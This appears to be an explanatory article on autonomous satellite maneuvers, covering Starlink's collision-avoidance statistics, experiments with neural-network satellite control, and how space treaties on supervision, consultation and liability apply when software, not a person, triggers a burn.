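# Space behavior norms and autonomous satellite maneuvers

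## What is an autonomous satellite maneuver, and how common is it?

Gravity mostly determines a satellite's orbit, though the thin upper atmosphere and sunlight also change it slightly. A maneuver is a deliberate change to that orbit, made by firing a thruster. Turning the satellite to point its antenna or camera elsewhere is not a maneuver, because it changes the satellite's attitude (the direction it points), not its orbit. A maneuver is autonomous when software selects and starts it without a person approving that particular maneuver.

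Most satellites fly in one of two regions. Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 kilometers, and in its busy lower part a satellite moves at roughly 7.5 kilometers a second and circles the planet in about an hour and a half. Geostationary orbit is about 35,800 kilometers above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in the time the planet takes to rotate once, so it stays over the same spot, which suits broadcasting and missile warning. The number of working satellites rose from about 10,000 to about 16,000 in the year to June 2026, according to Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026), and most of them are in low orbit.

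Operators maneuver mainly to raise a new satellite to its working altitude, restore altitude lost to air drag, and bring an old satellite down. They also maneuver because of conjunctions, which are predicted close approaches between two objects in orbit. Nobody knows exactly where either object will be, so analysts use the two predicted paths and the uncertainty in each to estimate the probability of collision, usually written Pc.

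A proximity operation is deliberate flight near another satellite to inspect, service, shadow or threaten it. A counterspace action is intended to deceive, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy another party's space system, for example by jamming its signals or ramming it. A proximity operation can be a repair visit or the first step in a counterspace action.

A norm is a shared expectation of how states and operators should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. For example, operators expect each other to publish where their satellites are about to go, though many do not.

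### What picks the action, and who approves it

Discussions of "AI satellites" often confuse the kind of software that picks an action with how much say a person has over that action, though the two vary independently.

Most automation in space runs on fixed rules. An engineer specifies a response to each condition, and the same input always gives the same output. Such rules can be enough for a spacecraft to navigate on its own. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), NASA's Deep Space One probe, launched in 1998, worked out its own position and maneuvered toward its target. More recently, in the StarFOX experiment, four CubeSats (small satellites built from ten-centimeter cubes) tracked their relative positions with onboard cameras, without GPS or guidance from the ground. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence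 (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) notes that StarFOX used classical estimation and tracking algorithms and no machine learning.

Learned control replaces the written rule with a neural network. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, a formula scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so engineers have to test the network to learn how it chooses actions. Whitney and Melville fed their network many combinations of battery charge and wheel speed and plotted which action it picked for each. "AI-controlled" is a fair description only when such a learned model selects the action.

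Operators are commonly involved in one of three ways. They can approve each action before it happens, which engineers call "human in the loop". They can watch and step in, which engineers call "human on the loop". Or they can decide in advance what the software may do and leave it to run. Whitney and Melville's plan for bringing a learned controller into service ends with two of these: first a "recommendation engine, where humans approve each action", and later an autonomous agent for which "humans preapprove action types". "Human authorization" can refer to either, although the operator's role differs greatly between them.

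Some satellites are moved by a simple threshold rule with nobody watching, while some sophisticated neural networks only make suggestions. Simple rules are by far the most common source of autonomous maneuvers today.

### From tracking data to burn

Most operators follow the same steps to avoid collisions, whether people or software carry them out. The details here come mostly from a July 1 report by SpaceX (2026), the operator of the Starlink internet constellation, to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses its satellites.

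1. Radars and telescopes track objects in orbit, and the 19th Space Defense Squadron, a US military unit, keeps the catalog. Operators can upload their own predicted paths, called ephemerides, to the website Space-Track.org. A good upload includes a covariance, a statement of how far off the prediction may be in each direction.
2. The squadron screens the paths against each other, in cycles of eight hours, and picks out the pairs that will pass close.
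3. A Conjunction Data Message goes to the operator, with the time of closest approach, the expected miss distance and the uncertainties.
4. The operator's software calculates Pc.
5. It compares Pc with a threshold that the operator chose beforehand.
6. If Pc is above the threshold, the satellite fires its thruster to widen the gap.
7. The operator publishes the new predicted path so that others can screen against it.

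The fourth step deserves a closer look, because everything after it hangs on one number. For a fast encounter the standard method looks at the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion and asks how much of the uncertainty falls inside a circle the size of the two objects together. If the uncertainty is the same in both directions and much larger than the objects, the answer is roughly

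Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius, d the predicted miss distance and σ the uncertainty. Take a combined radius of 10 meters and a predicted miss of 500 meters. With an uncertainty of 100 meters, Pc is about 2 in 100 million and no operator would stir. With an uncertainty of 200 meters it is about 5 in 100,000, nearly three thousand times higher, though the predicted paths are the same. Make the data far worse, with an uncertainty of 10 kilometers, and Pc falls back to 5 in 10 million, because the formula now spreads the other object over a huge area. Pc therefore measures the state of the tracking data as much as the danger, and a satellite that moves whenever Pc crosses a line is often reacting to poor information about an object that would have missed.

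Operators handle step five differently. Oktenli's *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (2026) cites the European Space Agency, where a Pc above 1 in 10,000 typically prompts several teams to prepare a maneuver, and people then decide whether to carry it out. In a fully automated chain, crossing the same threshold triggers the maneuver directly. Oktenli objects that such chains treat a measurement as an order, and proposes separating the evidence about where the objects are, the decision about what to do, and the authority to do it. Two conjunctions with the same Pc can call for different responses if one involves stale data, a crewed spacecraft, or another satellite that may be about to move.

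He does not want a person to approve every small correction, because at the present scale that could itself be dangerous. Operators would preauthorize small, reversible moves within defined limits and still require fresh human approval for large or ambiguous ones. In his view, an automated threshold is already a human authorization, given in advance for a whole class of maneuvers, but whoever set the number may have thought of it as a risk setting rather than a grant of authority. That seems right, and it means that a threshold alone does not adequately define what the software may do.

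Step seven matters more as fleets grow. Once a satellite has moved, every forecast based on its old path is out of date until the other operators receive the new one. If their satellites also respond according to rules, one avoidance maneuver can set off another, though Oktenli cautions that this does not make a cascade inevitable.

### Starlink's two hundred thousand dodges

From December 2025 through May 2026, SpaceX counted 65,137 avoidance maneuvers by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second-generation satellites, for a total of 207,152, or about 1,100 a day. The satellites maneuver when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds 3 in 10 million. SpaceX gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000, which is more than 300 times higher. SpaceX also uses miss-distance criteria but does not state their values.

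These are autonomous maneuvers by the definition above. SpaceX describes an "onboard collision avoidance system", and Infobae reports that the satellites move in response to an alert without waiting to coordinate with the other object's operator. People are sometimes involved, as SpaceX coordinated with other operators "hundreds of times" in the period, or for less than one maneuver in 200. The published trigger is a fixed rule, and nothing in the report suggests that a learned model decides, so there are no grounds for calling the world's largest source of autonomous maneuvers "AI-controlled".

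The totals have risen quickly. The figures below for the first two half-years come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and the figure for the third comes from Altagrove.

| Period | Starlink avoidance maneuvers |
| --- | --- |
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 |

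The last two rows add up to more than 355,000 maneuvers in a year, over three times the number for 2024, according to the Space.com article *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Each Starlink satellite now averages about 40 a year. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told New Scientist that most satellites made only a few maneuvers a year before Starlink, as reported in TechRider.ro's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025* (2026).

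Nearly all the satellites in the table were avoiding something that would have missed them. If each of the 207,152 conjunctions had carried a Pc of 3 in 10 million, ignoring all of them would have led to about 0.06 collisions on average. Many will have carried a higher Pc, so the real figure is higher. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, also says in Infobae's report that most of these objects would have missed, and adds that the maneuvers use up fuel and shorten a satellite's working life. The count nearly tripled between the first row and the second, faster than the fleet grew, but SpaceX calls its present threshold "even more conservative", and a stricter threshold raises the count even when traffic stays the same.

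Lewis puts the collision risk that remains after an avoidance maneuver at about one in a million, and observes that a million such maneuvers add up to a risk nobody can remove. His round figure is higher than SpaceX's own threshold of 3 in 10 million. If the risk left after each maneuver were 3 in 10 million, a million maneuvers would give 0.3 expected collisions instead of one, which is still a lot given that every maneuver worked as designed.

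SpaceX lists 22 events in the half-year in which a satellite failed to bring the risk down to its target. It attributes 19 to late or poor predictions of the other object's position, and three to a Space-Track.org outage that delayed the conjunction message. Five of the events involved a retired NASA science probe with long booms, which radars track poorly. Three more involved payloads from a single Chinese commercial launch that had reached Starlink's altitude before anyone had screened them properly. If this account is correct, the weak point is the data that goes into the rule. But the account is SpaceX's own, and there are few outside checks. The US Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA, SpaceX Enter Cooperative Agreement for Automated Collision Avoidance R&D* announced one, an evaluation of the company's software.

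Much of that missing data belongs to other operators. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports SpaceX's claim that Starlink encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites in 2026, and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths. SpaceX publishes its own flight paths every hour. It also counted about 164,000 close approaches in half a year within four hours of an unannounced maneuver by the other satellite.

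The burden of moving is also uneven. When another satellite passes through Starlink's altitudes, the two operators usually agree that the other operator will take responsibility for maneuvering early on and that Starlink will take over as the closest approach nears. SpaceX says that outside such agreements, other satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in the half-year. A single Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, caused 1,809 Starlink maneuvers, about ten a day.

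Nobody can say how common autonomous maneuvers are across all operators, because few others have to report theirs. Starlink's count is a floor.

### How many more satellites

The minimum number of maneuvers will rise as satellite constellations grow. SpaceX had just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in orbit in November 2026. In January of that year, the FCC raised the number of second-generation satellites it authorizes to 15,000, and SpaceX has asked for permission to go to 100,000. According to Infobae, SpaceX projects that Starlink will pass a million total maneuvers by June 2027 and make more than a million every year from 2030. Altagrove notes that Amazon and at least two Chinese operators are also filling low orbit with large constellations.

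Starmind is SpaceX's plan for data centers in orbit. In February, the FCC (2026) invited comment on SpaceX's application for up to one million satellites, and it approved the application, with conditions, on November 25. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions*, SpaceX must have 100,000 of the satellites working by November 2035 and the full number by November 2040, or lose the authorization. It may not launch any above 600 kilometers until it files a final plan for limiting debris there. Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* adds that the orbits will run from 500 to 1,002 kilometers and that SpaceX must report close approaches and course changes every six months.

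Approval doesn't guarantee launch, and Amazon has questioned whether SpaceX can deploy close to this many satellites. Still, a million satellites that each maneuvered 40 times a year would make about 110,000 maneuvers a day. The rate could be higher because, as Sgobba explains, doubling the number of satellites in an altitude band roughly quadruples the number of pairs to monitor. It could also be lower, because an operator can space out its own satellites so that they rarely come close to each other. At either rate, people could not approve each maneuver by hand.

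### Learned control has turned satellites, and moved them only in simulation

Two teams have reported letting a neural network control a satellite in orbit. Both networks controlled attitude.

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) claim the first successful demonstration of its kind. The team at the University of Würzburg in Germany trained a controller entirely in simulation, ran it on the small satellite InnoCube and compared it with the classical controller already on board. The main difficulty in such work is that a network can come to depend on features of the simulator that the real satellite does not share.

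The US Air Force Research Laboratory followed in July 2026. AFRL (2026) reports that its staff uploaded a network trained by reinforcement learning to a CubeSat, and that the network oriented the satellite to meet the mission's objective while avoiding hazardous conditions, within a single orbit and without human intervention. The flight also carried two safety systems, a "watchdog" to detect situations outside what engineers had verified and "guardrails" to intervene near a safety limit. Both ran in shadow mode, recording what they would have done without being able to intervene. The flight shows that the laboratory was willing to give the network control for a short time, but the announcement gives no pointing accuracy or number of trials, so it provides little evidence of the network's reliability.

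China may have done something similar. Mediasat, a Ukrainian trade site, ran a headline about Chinese scientists handing control of a satellite to an AI, but it is unclear from the headline whether the AI could fire thrusters or only turn the spacecraft.

Whitney, of the University of Florida, and Melville, of AFRL, designed a more cautious flight experiment. Their network chose among three high-level actions: drift, turn the solar panels to the sun, or shed the momentum that builds up in the wheels that turn the satellite. They trained it on a digital copy of a real CubeSat and designed it to run on board in an isolated compartment, where it received live data and predicted what it would do but could not command anything. They also reviewed earlier research on learned satellite control, including work on holding a position in low orbit with weak thrusters, and found that the trained models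 they surveyed had run only in simulation.

The fullest work on learned maneuvers comes from AFRL's STARS program, described by Hobbs and colleagues, in which neural networks command thrust. In the simulator, one or more satellites fly around another until they have seen its whole surface in sunlight, or they approach it and dock. The researchers assumed from the start that nobody could fully verify such a network, so they put a filter, called run time assurance, between it and the thrusters. Each safety limit, such as a minimum distance, is written as a function h of the satellite's state that stays at zero or above while the limit holds. If the network's thrust would take the satellite out of the region where every h ≥ 0, the filter changes it. One version switches to a verified backup controller. Another finds the permitted thrust u closest to the desired thrust u_des by minimizing ‖u_des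 − u‖².

This is one way engineers set limits beforehand, but networks trained with the filter came to rely on it in risky states unless the scoring penalized each intervention. The team and researchers at Stanford proved that one docking network would always arrive and never crash from anywhere in a bounded region, but only for a simplified two-dimensional problem. The operator also has a narrower role than "on the loop" suggests. In the prototype interface, an operator can choose a pretrained network, adjust the limits, or override everything with scripted commands, but has few ways to direct a particular action once a network is running.

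Outside the simulator, the program ran tests with drones that imitate the motion of satellites in a laboratory. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports one such test of inspection by a learned model. No test in the open literature appears to have used a learned model to change a satellite's orbit yet.

### What is public about military proximity operations

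Spacecraft have flown autonomously near other satellites since at least 2005, and the early missions did not need machine learning. That year, NASA's DART spacecraft used preprogrammed software to try to rendezvous with a passive satellite without help from the ground, but it hit the satellite after a series of faults. In 2007, the US military experiment Orbital Express autonomously performed rendezvous, capture, refueling and fly-around inspection with a client satellite built for the purpose. Hobbs and colleagues cite both missions as forerunners of STARS.

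The technique has existed for almost twenty years, but armed forces publish little about how they control today's military inspection satellites. It would therefore be rash to assume either that people on the ground choose every thrust or that they don't. Open sources do not establish whether any of these satellites selects its own maneuvers near a foreign spacecraft, or whether any has standing permission to dodge or pursue an approaching one. They also do not show a learned model doing either in orbit.

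Some research on autonomous maneuvers has military ties. According to Mediasat's account of the AFRL flight, the military motive is that an adversary may cut the link to the ground or disable the control center, and a satellite that can operate without them is harder to defeat. STARS describes its purpose as satellite servicing and its mission as hypothetical, though members of the US Space Force helped shape the operator's interface. Its inspection task is to fly around another object until every lit surface has come into view, which a satellite could do whether or not the object's owner had agreed.

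## Do existing space rules assume a human decision behind each maneuver?

Neither of the two main treaties on satellites requires a person to approve a maneuver. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets out what states may do in space and holds them responsible for it, and the Liability Convention of 1972 adds rules on compensation for damage. Neither contains a rule on how a satellite should change its orbit (United Nations, 2002). The Outer Space Treaty mentions "manoeuvres" only once, in a ban on military exercises on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

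The drafters still assumed that people would be in charge, since they wrote of supervising, consulting, having "reason to believe" and being at fault. Whether an autonomous satellite can comply depends on when those people have to act. If a rule requires someone to judge each burn, Starlink's automatic avoidance breaks it about 1,100 times a day, but automatic avoidance can comply with a rule that requires someone to license the satellite and set its limits.

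Governments have since added softer rules. In 2019 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted voluntary guidelines on keeping orbits usable, which the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs published as *Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities* (2021). In 2021 the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, gave his department five "tenets" of responsible behavior in space. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and other governments made the same pledge.

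| What the rule regulates | Rules | When it needs a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical effects | Outer Space Treaty Article VII (liability for damage); the missile-test pledge; the tenets on debris, harmful interference and safe separation | At no particular time, because the result is what counts |
| Plans and notice | Outer Space Treaty Article V (dangers to astronauts) and Article IX (consultation); the 2019 guidelines on conjunctions and contact points; the tenet on notifications | While planning the activity, and whenever another operator needs an answer |
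| Supervision and fault | Outer Space Treaty Article VI; Liability Convention Article III; the 2019 guideline on supervision | When designing, testing and licensing the system, and while overseeing it |
| Intent and attitude to others | Outer Space Treaty Article IX (due regard); the tenet on due regard and professional conduct | When choosing the mission and the satellite's limits |

### Rules about effects

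Under the Liability Convention, the launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. "Launching state" covers any state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If an autonomous satellite lowered its orbit by mistake and a piece of it landed on a house, the homeowner's government would have to show what fell and whose it was, but not who, if anyone, commanded the maneuver.

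The only claim made under the Liability Convention up to 2008 concerned damage on the ground, according to *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi, 2008). In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive fragments across northern Canada. Canada asked for about six million Canadian dollars to cover the search and cleanup, and it did not need to prove that a Soviet controller had made a mistake. The Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay roughly half, without explicitly accepting liability under the convention.

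The Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, which Pedrazzi reads as chiefly meaning physical damage from an impact. A launching state therefore probably owes other operators nothing when its autonomous satellite forces them to burn fuel and redo their plans, however often this happens.

Three of the tenets in Austin's one-page memo also concern effects, according to Breaking Defense's *In a First, SecDef Pledges DoD to Space Norms* (2021): limit long-lived debris, avoid harmful interference, and maintain "safe separation and safe trajectory". An engineer can turn a minimum separation into a limit that software enforces, as the run time assurance filter in the STARS program does. A rule against harmful interference is harder to program, because someone first has to decide what counts as harm.

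The tenets cover fewer satellites than their wording suggests. John Hill, then the Pentagon's acting head of space policy, told reporters that they were meant only for the department's own operators, SpaceNews reported. Austin followed up in February 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Tenet Derived Responsible Behaviors in Space* (2023), which attached specific behaviors to each tenet but still covered only military operations, according to SpaceNews. The tenets do not cover Starlink, which is a commercial constellation.

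The missile-test pledge has even less to do with autonomy. It covers one source of debris, destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth straight at a satellite. A government would break it whether an officer or a computer started the launch. Ramming one satellite with another would not break it, because the pledge does not cover weapons already in orbit.

### What "continuing supervision" requires

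Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. It also requires the "appropriate" state to authorize those private activities and keep them under "continuing supervision". The state authorizes and supervises an activity, such as operating a constellation, but the article does not require anyone to approve each maneuver.

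The 2019 guidelines describe supervision in similar terms. States should see that operators have the technical skill to work safely, have procedures for every phase of a mission, and assess the risks their activities pose. Each operator should have senior managers committed to sustainability and a contact point for coordinating "potentially urgent measures". These measures depend on people in management, engineering and licensing, none of whom needs to watch a maneuver as it happens.

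The treaty does not specify how often or how thoroughly a state must inspect an autonomous system to claim that it supervises it. In the United States, SpaceX's half-yearly reports show the FCC what the system has already done, but an evaluation of the software itself would give the agency a better idea of what the system might do next. A regulator that didn't know what triggers an autonomous fleet's maneuvers, or what limits apply to them, would have a hard time arguing that it was supervising the fleet.

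Software also makes it less obvious which state is the "appropriate" one. A working group on AI discussed this in the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), which the institute's president describes as a contribution to debate, not the institute's formal position. The group imagined a communications satellite whose operator, AI developer, cloud server, and data center are each in a different country. One member argued that the developer's state could be responsible if it alone could supervise maintenance and updates. Others preferred the state that deploys and controls the satellite.

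The second view fits the treaty better. Article VI concerns activities in outer space, and the operator carries them out. The developer may not know where the satellite is or what else is flying near it. But the lone member has identified a real problem with learned controllers. An operator can read a fixed rule and change a number in it, but may need the developer's help to retrain a neural network. The operator's state would then be supervising a company that could not fix its satellite without the developer.

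Article IX's requirement of "due regard" to other states' interests works in much the same way. Regard has to come from a person, such as an engineer who programs the satellite to keep well away from crewed stations or to stay put when another operator has agreed to move. Someone who clicked "approve" 1,100 times a day might show less regard than that engineer. The Pentagon's matching tenet, which adds that operators should act "in a professional manner", also seems to be about how people prepare and run a system.

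Intent matters little in these texts. The Liability Convention makes intent to cause damage a legal test only in the rule that lets a launching state reduce what it owes for damage on the ground if the claimant's side contributed to it deliberately or through gross negligence. For military satellites, the more important exception is Article III of the Outer Space Treaty, which applies the UN Charter to space. The Charter forbids threats of force, and it is hard to call a close approach a threat without judging its purpose. That purpose could lie in the order that sent the satellite there, even if software chose the individual burns.

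### Notice of dangers and conjunctions

Article V of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to inform each other, or the UN secretary-general, "immediately" of phenomena in space that could endanger astronauts. The duty applies whether a person or a program detects the danger, and a program could send the warning sooner. It may well cover a satellite heading for a crewed station, but it doesn't cover a close pass between two uncrewed satellites.

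The 2019 guidelines go further for ordinary traffic, though they are voluntary and state that they create no new legal obligation. They recommend that every spacecraft able to adjust its path have its current and planned paths checked for conjunctions throughout controlled flight. Operators that cannot do this themselves should seek help from a service that works around the clock. States should also share experience to work toward "consistent criteria" for estimating collision risk and deciding when to maneuver.

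All of this is compatible with automation. A programmer needs consistent criteria to write an avoidance rule, and two automatic systems following the same criteria would be easier to predict than two tired flight controllers. Under the guidelines on contact points, States should publish contact details for bodies authorized to exchange information on conjunctions, including those that process incoming warnings and take precautions. A program could handle the routine messages, but when another operator asks whether a satellite will stay on its current orbit, someone with authority over the satellite's rules must be able to answer or have given the program an answer in advance.

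### Has autonomy outpaced Article IX?

In *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (2025), Matthew Ormsbee, who directs space law at the US Air Force Academy, argues that the consultation duty in Article IX has stopped working. He reads the article as requiring states and private operators to consult before any activity that may harmfully interfere with others, which assumes that they have time to talk. Automated systems now change orbits in "split-second decisions", too quickly for consultation, and some of these changes may themselves be harmful interference. He warns that Article IX could become meaningless if the law stays as it is.

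He also complains that the standard for harmful interference doesn't account for how networks of autonomous satellites affect each other. He adds that disagreement among powerful countries has kept anyone from updating the treaty to settle who is responsible when automated systems interact.

Some of his examples go beyond the public evidence. He writes that the European Space Agency uses machine learning to predict collisions and automatically adjust orbits, whereas Oktenli describes teams of people at the agency deciding whether to move a satellite. He also credits the Pentagon's Blackjack program with showing that AI-enabled satellites could adjust their own orbits, but he doesn't describe the test. His legal argument depends on what Article IX says rather than on these examples, since satellites already move under fixed rules without waiting for a conversation.

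Article IX places the duty to consult on states. A state must consult if it "has reason to believe" that an activity "planned by it or its nationals" would cause potentially harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities. A company's plans can therefore trigger the duty, but its government must do the consulting. Ormsbee misreads the text in stating that the article also binds private operators. The mistake matters because it makes Article IX look like a rule for the two operators in a conjunction, who may have only hours to act.

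A second sentence in Article IX lets a worried state request consultation about another's activity. It refers only to an activity "planned by another State Party" and doesn't mention that state's nationals, so a government could cite the omission to avoid discussing a private fleet. The better reading seems to be that private fleets are covered, because Article VI already treats private activities as national ones.

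It is also unclear whether a single avoidance burn counts as a planned activity. It might, because the treaty doesn't define "activity" and the software plans the burn before making it. A large burn that took a satellite toward a crewed station might also count. But the words "activity or experiment" and "before proceeding" suggest a project with a start date. The clause grew out of arguments over Project West Ford, an American experiment that released a belt of fine copper needles into orbit in 1963. Officials could have discussed the experiment for months beforehand, and astronomers in other countries had good reason to want them to.

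The threshold for consultation supports the same conclusion. A state must consult others only when it has reason to expect potentially harmful interference. *SPS International Agreements*, the Space Studies Institute's 1978 study of solar power satellites, also notes this threshold and adds that an objecting state gets no veto. Most avoidance burns are too small to give any such reason. If each one required consultation, the US government would be consulting other states about Starlink constantly.

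A routine burn probably falls outside Article IX's consultation duty whether a person or a program starts it. The duty does apply to the decision to operate a fleet that makes such burns automatically, and that decision leaves plenty of time to consult. The FCC approved SpaceX's million-satellite plan about nine months after calling for comments on it, and the US government could have held consultations during that time. Engineers can estimate before launch how many maneuvers a fleet will make and whose forecasts they will disrupt.

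It may not matter whether an official has looked at the estimate, because a state can have *reason* to believe something that nobody in its government believes. If a company's simulations show its satellites repeatedly cutting across another country's fleet, that reason exists. It is less clear whether a company's knowledge counts as its state's knowledge, and a government would be wise to require companies to disclose such results as a condition of the license.

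Ormsbee's complaint about interactions is stronger. Two fleets could each have a sensible avoidance rule, yet their satellites could respond to each other and end up in the path of a third. Neither government would have planned that interaction, and each may have tested only its own system. Article IX covers what a state or its nationals plan, so it offers little help with an outcome that nobody planned or had reason to expect. Ormsbee's proposed remedies include disclosure of how far operators rely on autonomy and "instantaneous consultations" between machines. Whether or not they were useful, such consultations would be coordination between operators and could not fulfill a duty that belongs to governments.

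### The state answers, whoever or whatever decides

His third complaint, about responsibility, is easier to answer. Under Article VI, a state is responsible for national activities in space whether an agency or a company carries them out, and regardless of how that agency or company makes its decisions. The space law institute's working group likewise concludes that a collision avoidance system that runs as part of a satellite system is part of the same national activity.

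Space law makes states responsible for what private companies do in orbit, which is stricter than international law generally is. A state is normally responsible for its own organs and for people acting under its authority or control, and for private conduct only if it had a duty to prevent it. Pedrazzi traces the exception to a compromise early in the space age. The Soviet Union wanted to ban private activity in space and the United States wanted to allow it, so they agreed to allow it and make states responsible for it. A government that accepts responsibility for everything a private company does in orbit has no obvious way to deny responsibility for what the company's software does there.

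On a minority view, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty obliges a state only to authorize and supervise, so a state that did both properly could escape responsibility for a private violation beyond its control. Pedrazzi attributes this view to "at least one scholar" and cites his own earlier work. States would be more tempted to use this defense for autonomous satellites, because they could present almost any unexpected maneuver as beyond their control. That is a good reason to prefer the prevailing view, since the minority view would let a state reduce its responsibility by licensing systems it didn't understand.

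Responsibility does not settle who pays, however. For collisions in orbit, the Liability Convention requires fault.

### A dodge that hits a third satellite

Suppose a French company's satellite has automatic collision avoidance. A message warns of a close pass with an old Russian rocket stage, the probability of collision exceeds the company's threshold, and the satellite fires its thruster. It misses the rocket stage but hits a Japanese mapping satellite. France and Japan each launched their own satellite from their own territory.

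Under Article III of the convention, France owes Japan compensation only if the damage is due to the fault of France or "persons for whom it is responsible". On the prevailing reading of Article VI, those persons include the company. They don't include the software, because software is not a legal person. Japan therefore has to prove that a person or an organization did something wrong.

| What may have gone wrong | Whose fault it would probably be | What would show it | Who has the evidence |
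| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software never checked the new path against other satellites | The French company | Onboard logs and design documents | The company |
| It checked against an old Japanese path when a newer one was available | The French company | Upload and download times | The tracking service and the company |
| The Japanese satellite had just moved without notice | The Japanese operator, or nobody | Thruster logs and independent radar tracks | The Japanese operator and tracking services |
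| The tracking service sent late or wrong data | Perhaps nobody for whom France answers | Archived conjunction messages | The tracking service and the company |
| A foreign developer's code had a hidden defect | The developer, and the company if its tests were poor | Source code and test records | The developer and the company |
| The French regulator licensed the system without asking how anyone had tested it | France itself | The license file | The French government |

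Japan should win on the first two rows. The 2019 guidelines recommend screening planned paths as well as current ones, and a company that lets a satellite move itself without that screening has chosen to risk a collision with nearby satellites. Japan's case is much weaker on the third row, which is a realistic version of the accident because Starlink satellites often pass close to others that have just maneuvered unannounced.

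The company's threshold would also come under attack, because the Russian stage would very probably have missed. Let p₀ be the probability of hitting the stage without the burn, p₁ the probability after it, and q the extra probability, summed over everything else in orbit, of hitting something on the new path. The burn makes space safer only if

q < p₀ − p₁

If a satellite maneuvers when its collision risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, it has to check that the new path adds less than about that much risk. At Starlink's threshold of 3 in 10 million, a maneuver triggered just above the threshold has to add less than 3 in 10 million. A lower threshold therefore requires a more careful check of the new path, and that check is limited by the accuracy of the flight paths that other operators share. A company that set a low threshold but skimped on the check would make some of its maneuvers more dangerous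 than doing nothing.

A tribunal would need a standard to judge any of this, and Pedrazzi noted in 2008 that space had no clear standards of diligence. Japan could now cite the 2019 guidelines as evidence of what careful operators do, though not as a source of legal duty. It could also cite a technical standard from the International Organization for Standardization, *Space systems — Identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions between orbiting objects* (2026). The company's license and operating manual may be better evidence still, since the company would struggle to call its own rules unreasonable. Ormsbee proposes a "reasonable person" standard for attributing responsibility, under which a tribunal would ask much the same thing about what the people behind the system should have done.

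The International Institute of Space Law working group considers a similar accident, in which an avoidance system misreads its sensors and damages another satellite. Its report suggests that the fault might lie in programming, testing or deployment rather than in the "behavior" of the state or anyone it is responsible for. But people program, test and deploy software, and if they work for the French company, Article III covers their behavior. The fifth row of the table is harder, because a foreign developer made the mistake and the company tested the product as well as anyone could. France may then not be at fault at all, and Japan would have to claim against the developer's state or sue over a defective product. Such a lawsuit may also be difficult, since the working group quotes contracts in which ordinary AI suppliers disclaim liability for what their systems produce.

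Pagallo, Bassi and Durante (2023) argue in *The Normative Challenges of AI in Outer Space* that the autonomy and opacity of AI put further strain on a legal framework in which fault was already hard to establish. They have a point about learned controllers, because a tribunal could feed the network the same sensor readings and watch it make the same choice without learning whether a competent engineer should have foreseen it. When the software follows fixed rules, however, an investigator with the code, the threshold and the input data can reconstruct the decision exactly, which no one can do from a human operator's memory.

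The code and data are harder to obtain. The convention does not require France to hand over the company's logs. Japan must bring its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If a year of negotiation fails, either side can demand a three-member Claims Commission. Choosing its chairman can take six months and its decision another year, so Japan might wait two and a half years for an award. That award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed beforehand to treat it as binding. No state had set up such a commission when Pedrazzi wrote. Japan's operator could sue in the French courts instead, and might find it easier to obtain documents there.

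Many likely collisions would never reach this procedure. The convention does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals, so American law would govern an accident between Starlink and Amazon's satellites. It is also unclear how Article III applies when both satellites were launched from the same country. For example, the United States is one of the launching states of a Japanese satellite launched from Florida, so it is awkward to say that a Starlink satellite that crashed into it belonged to "another" launching state.

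Ormsbee wants a state whose automated system causes a collision to be liable for later damage from the debris, and Article IV of the convention already provides for some of this. Suppose a fragment from the collision destroys a Brazilian satellite a week later. If either France or Japan was at fault in the first collision, Brazil can claim full compensation from either of them. The two then split the compensation according to their shares of the fault, or equally if nobody can establish the shares. On a literal reading, Japan could lose its satellite to a French company's software and still pay half of Brazil's claim, because the logs it needed to prove it was not at fault were in France.

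## How much time does orbit leave for a human decision?

A government can supervise a satellite's software in advance, but a person can approve a particular maneuver only if there is time. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a June 2026 essay in The Space Review, claims that there often isn't. Its hypothetical example is a US early warning satellite in geostationary orbit that detects another satellite closing in and has "mere seconds" to dodge. The essay says a "massive light-time delay" between the satellite and the ground makes real-time human control "physically impossible".

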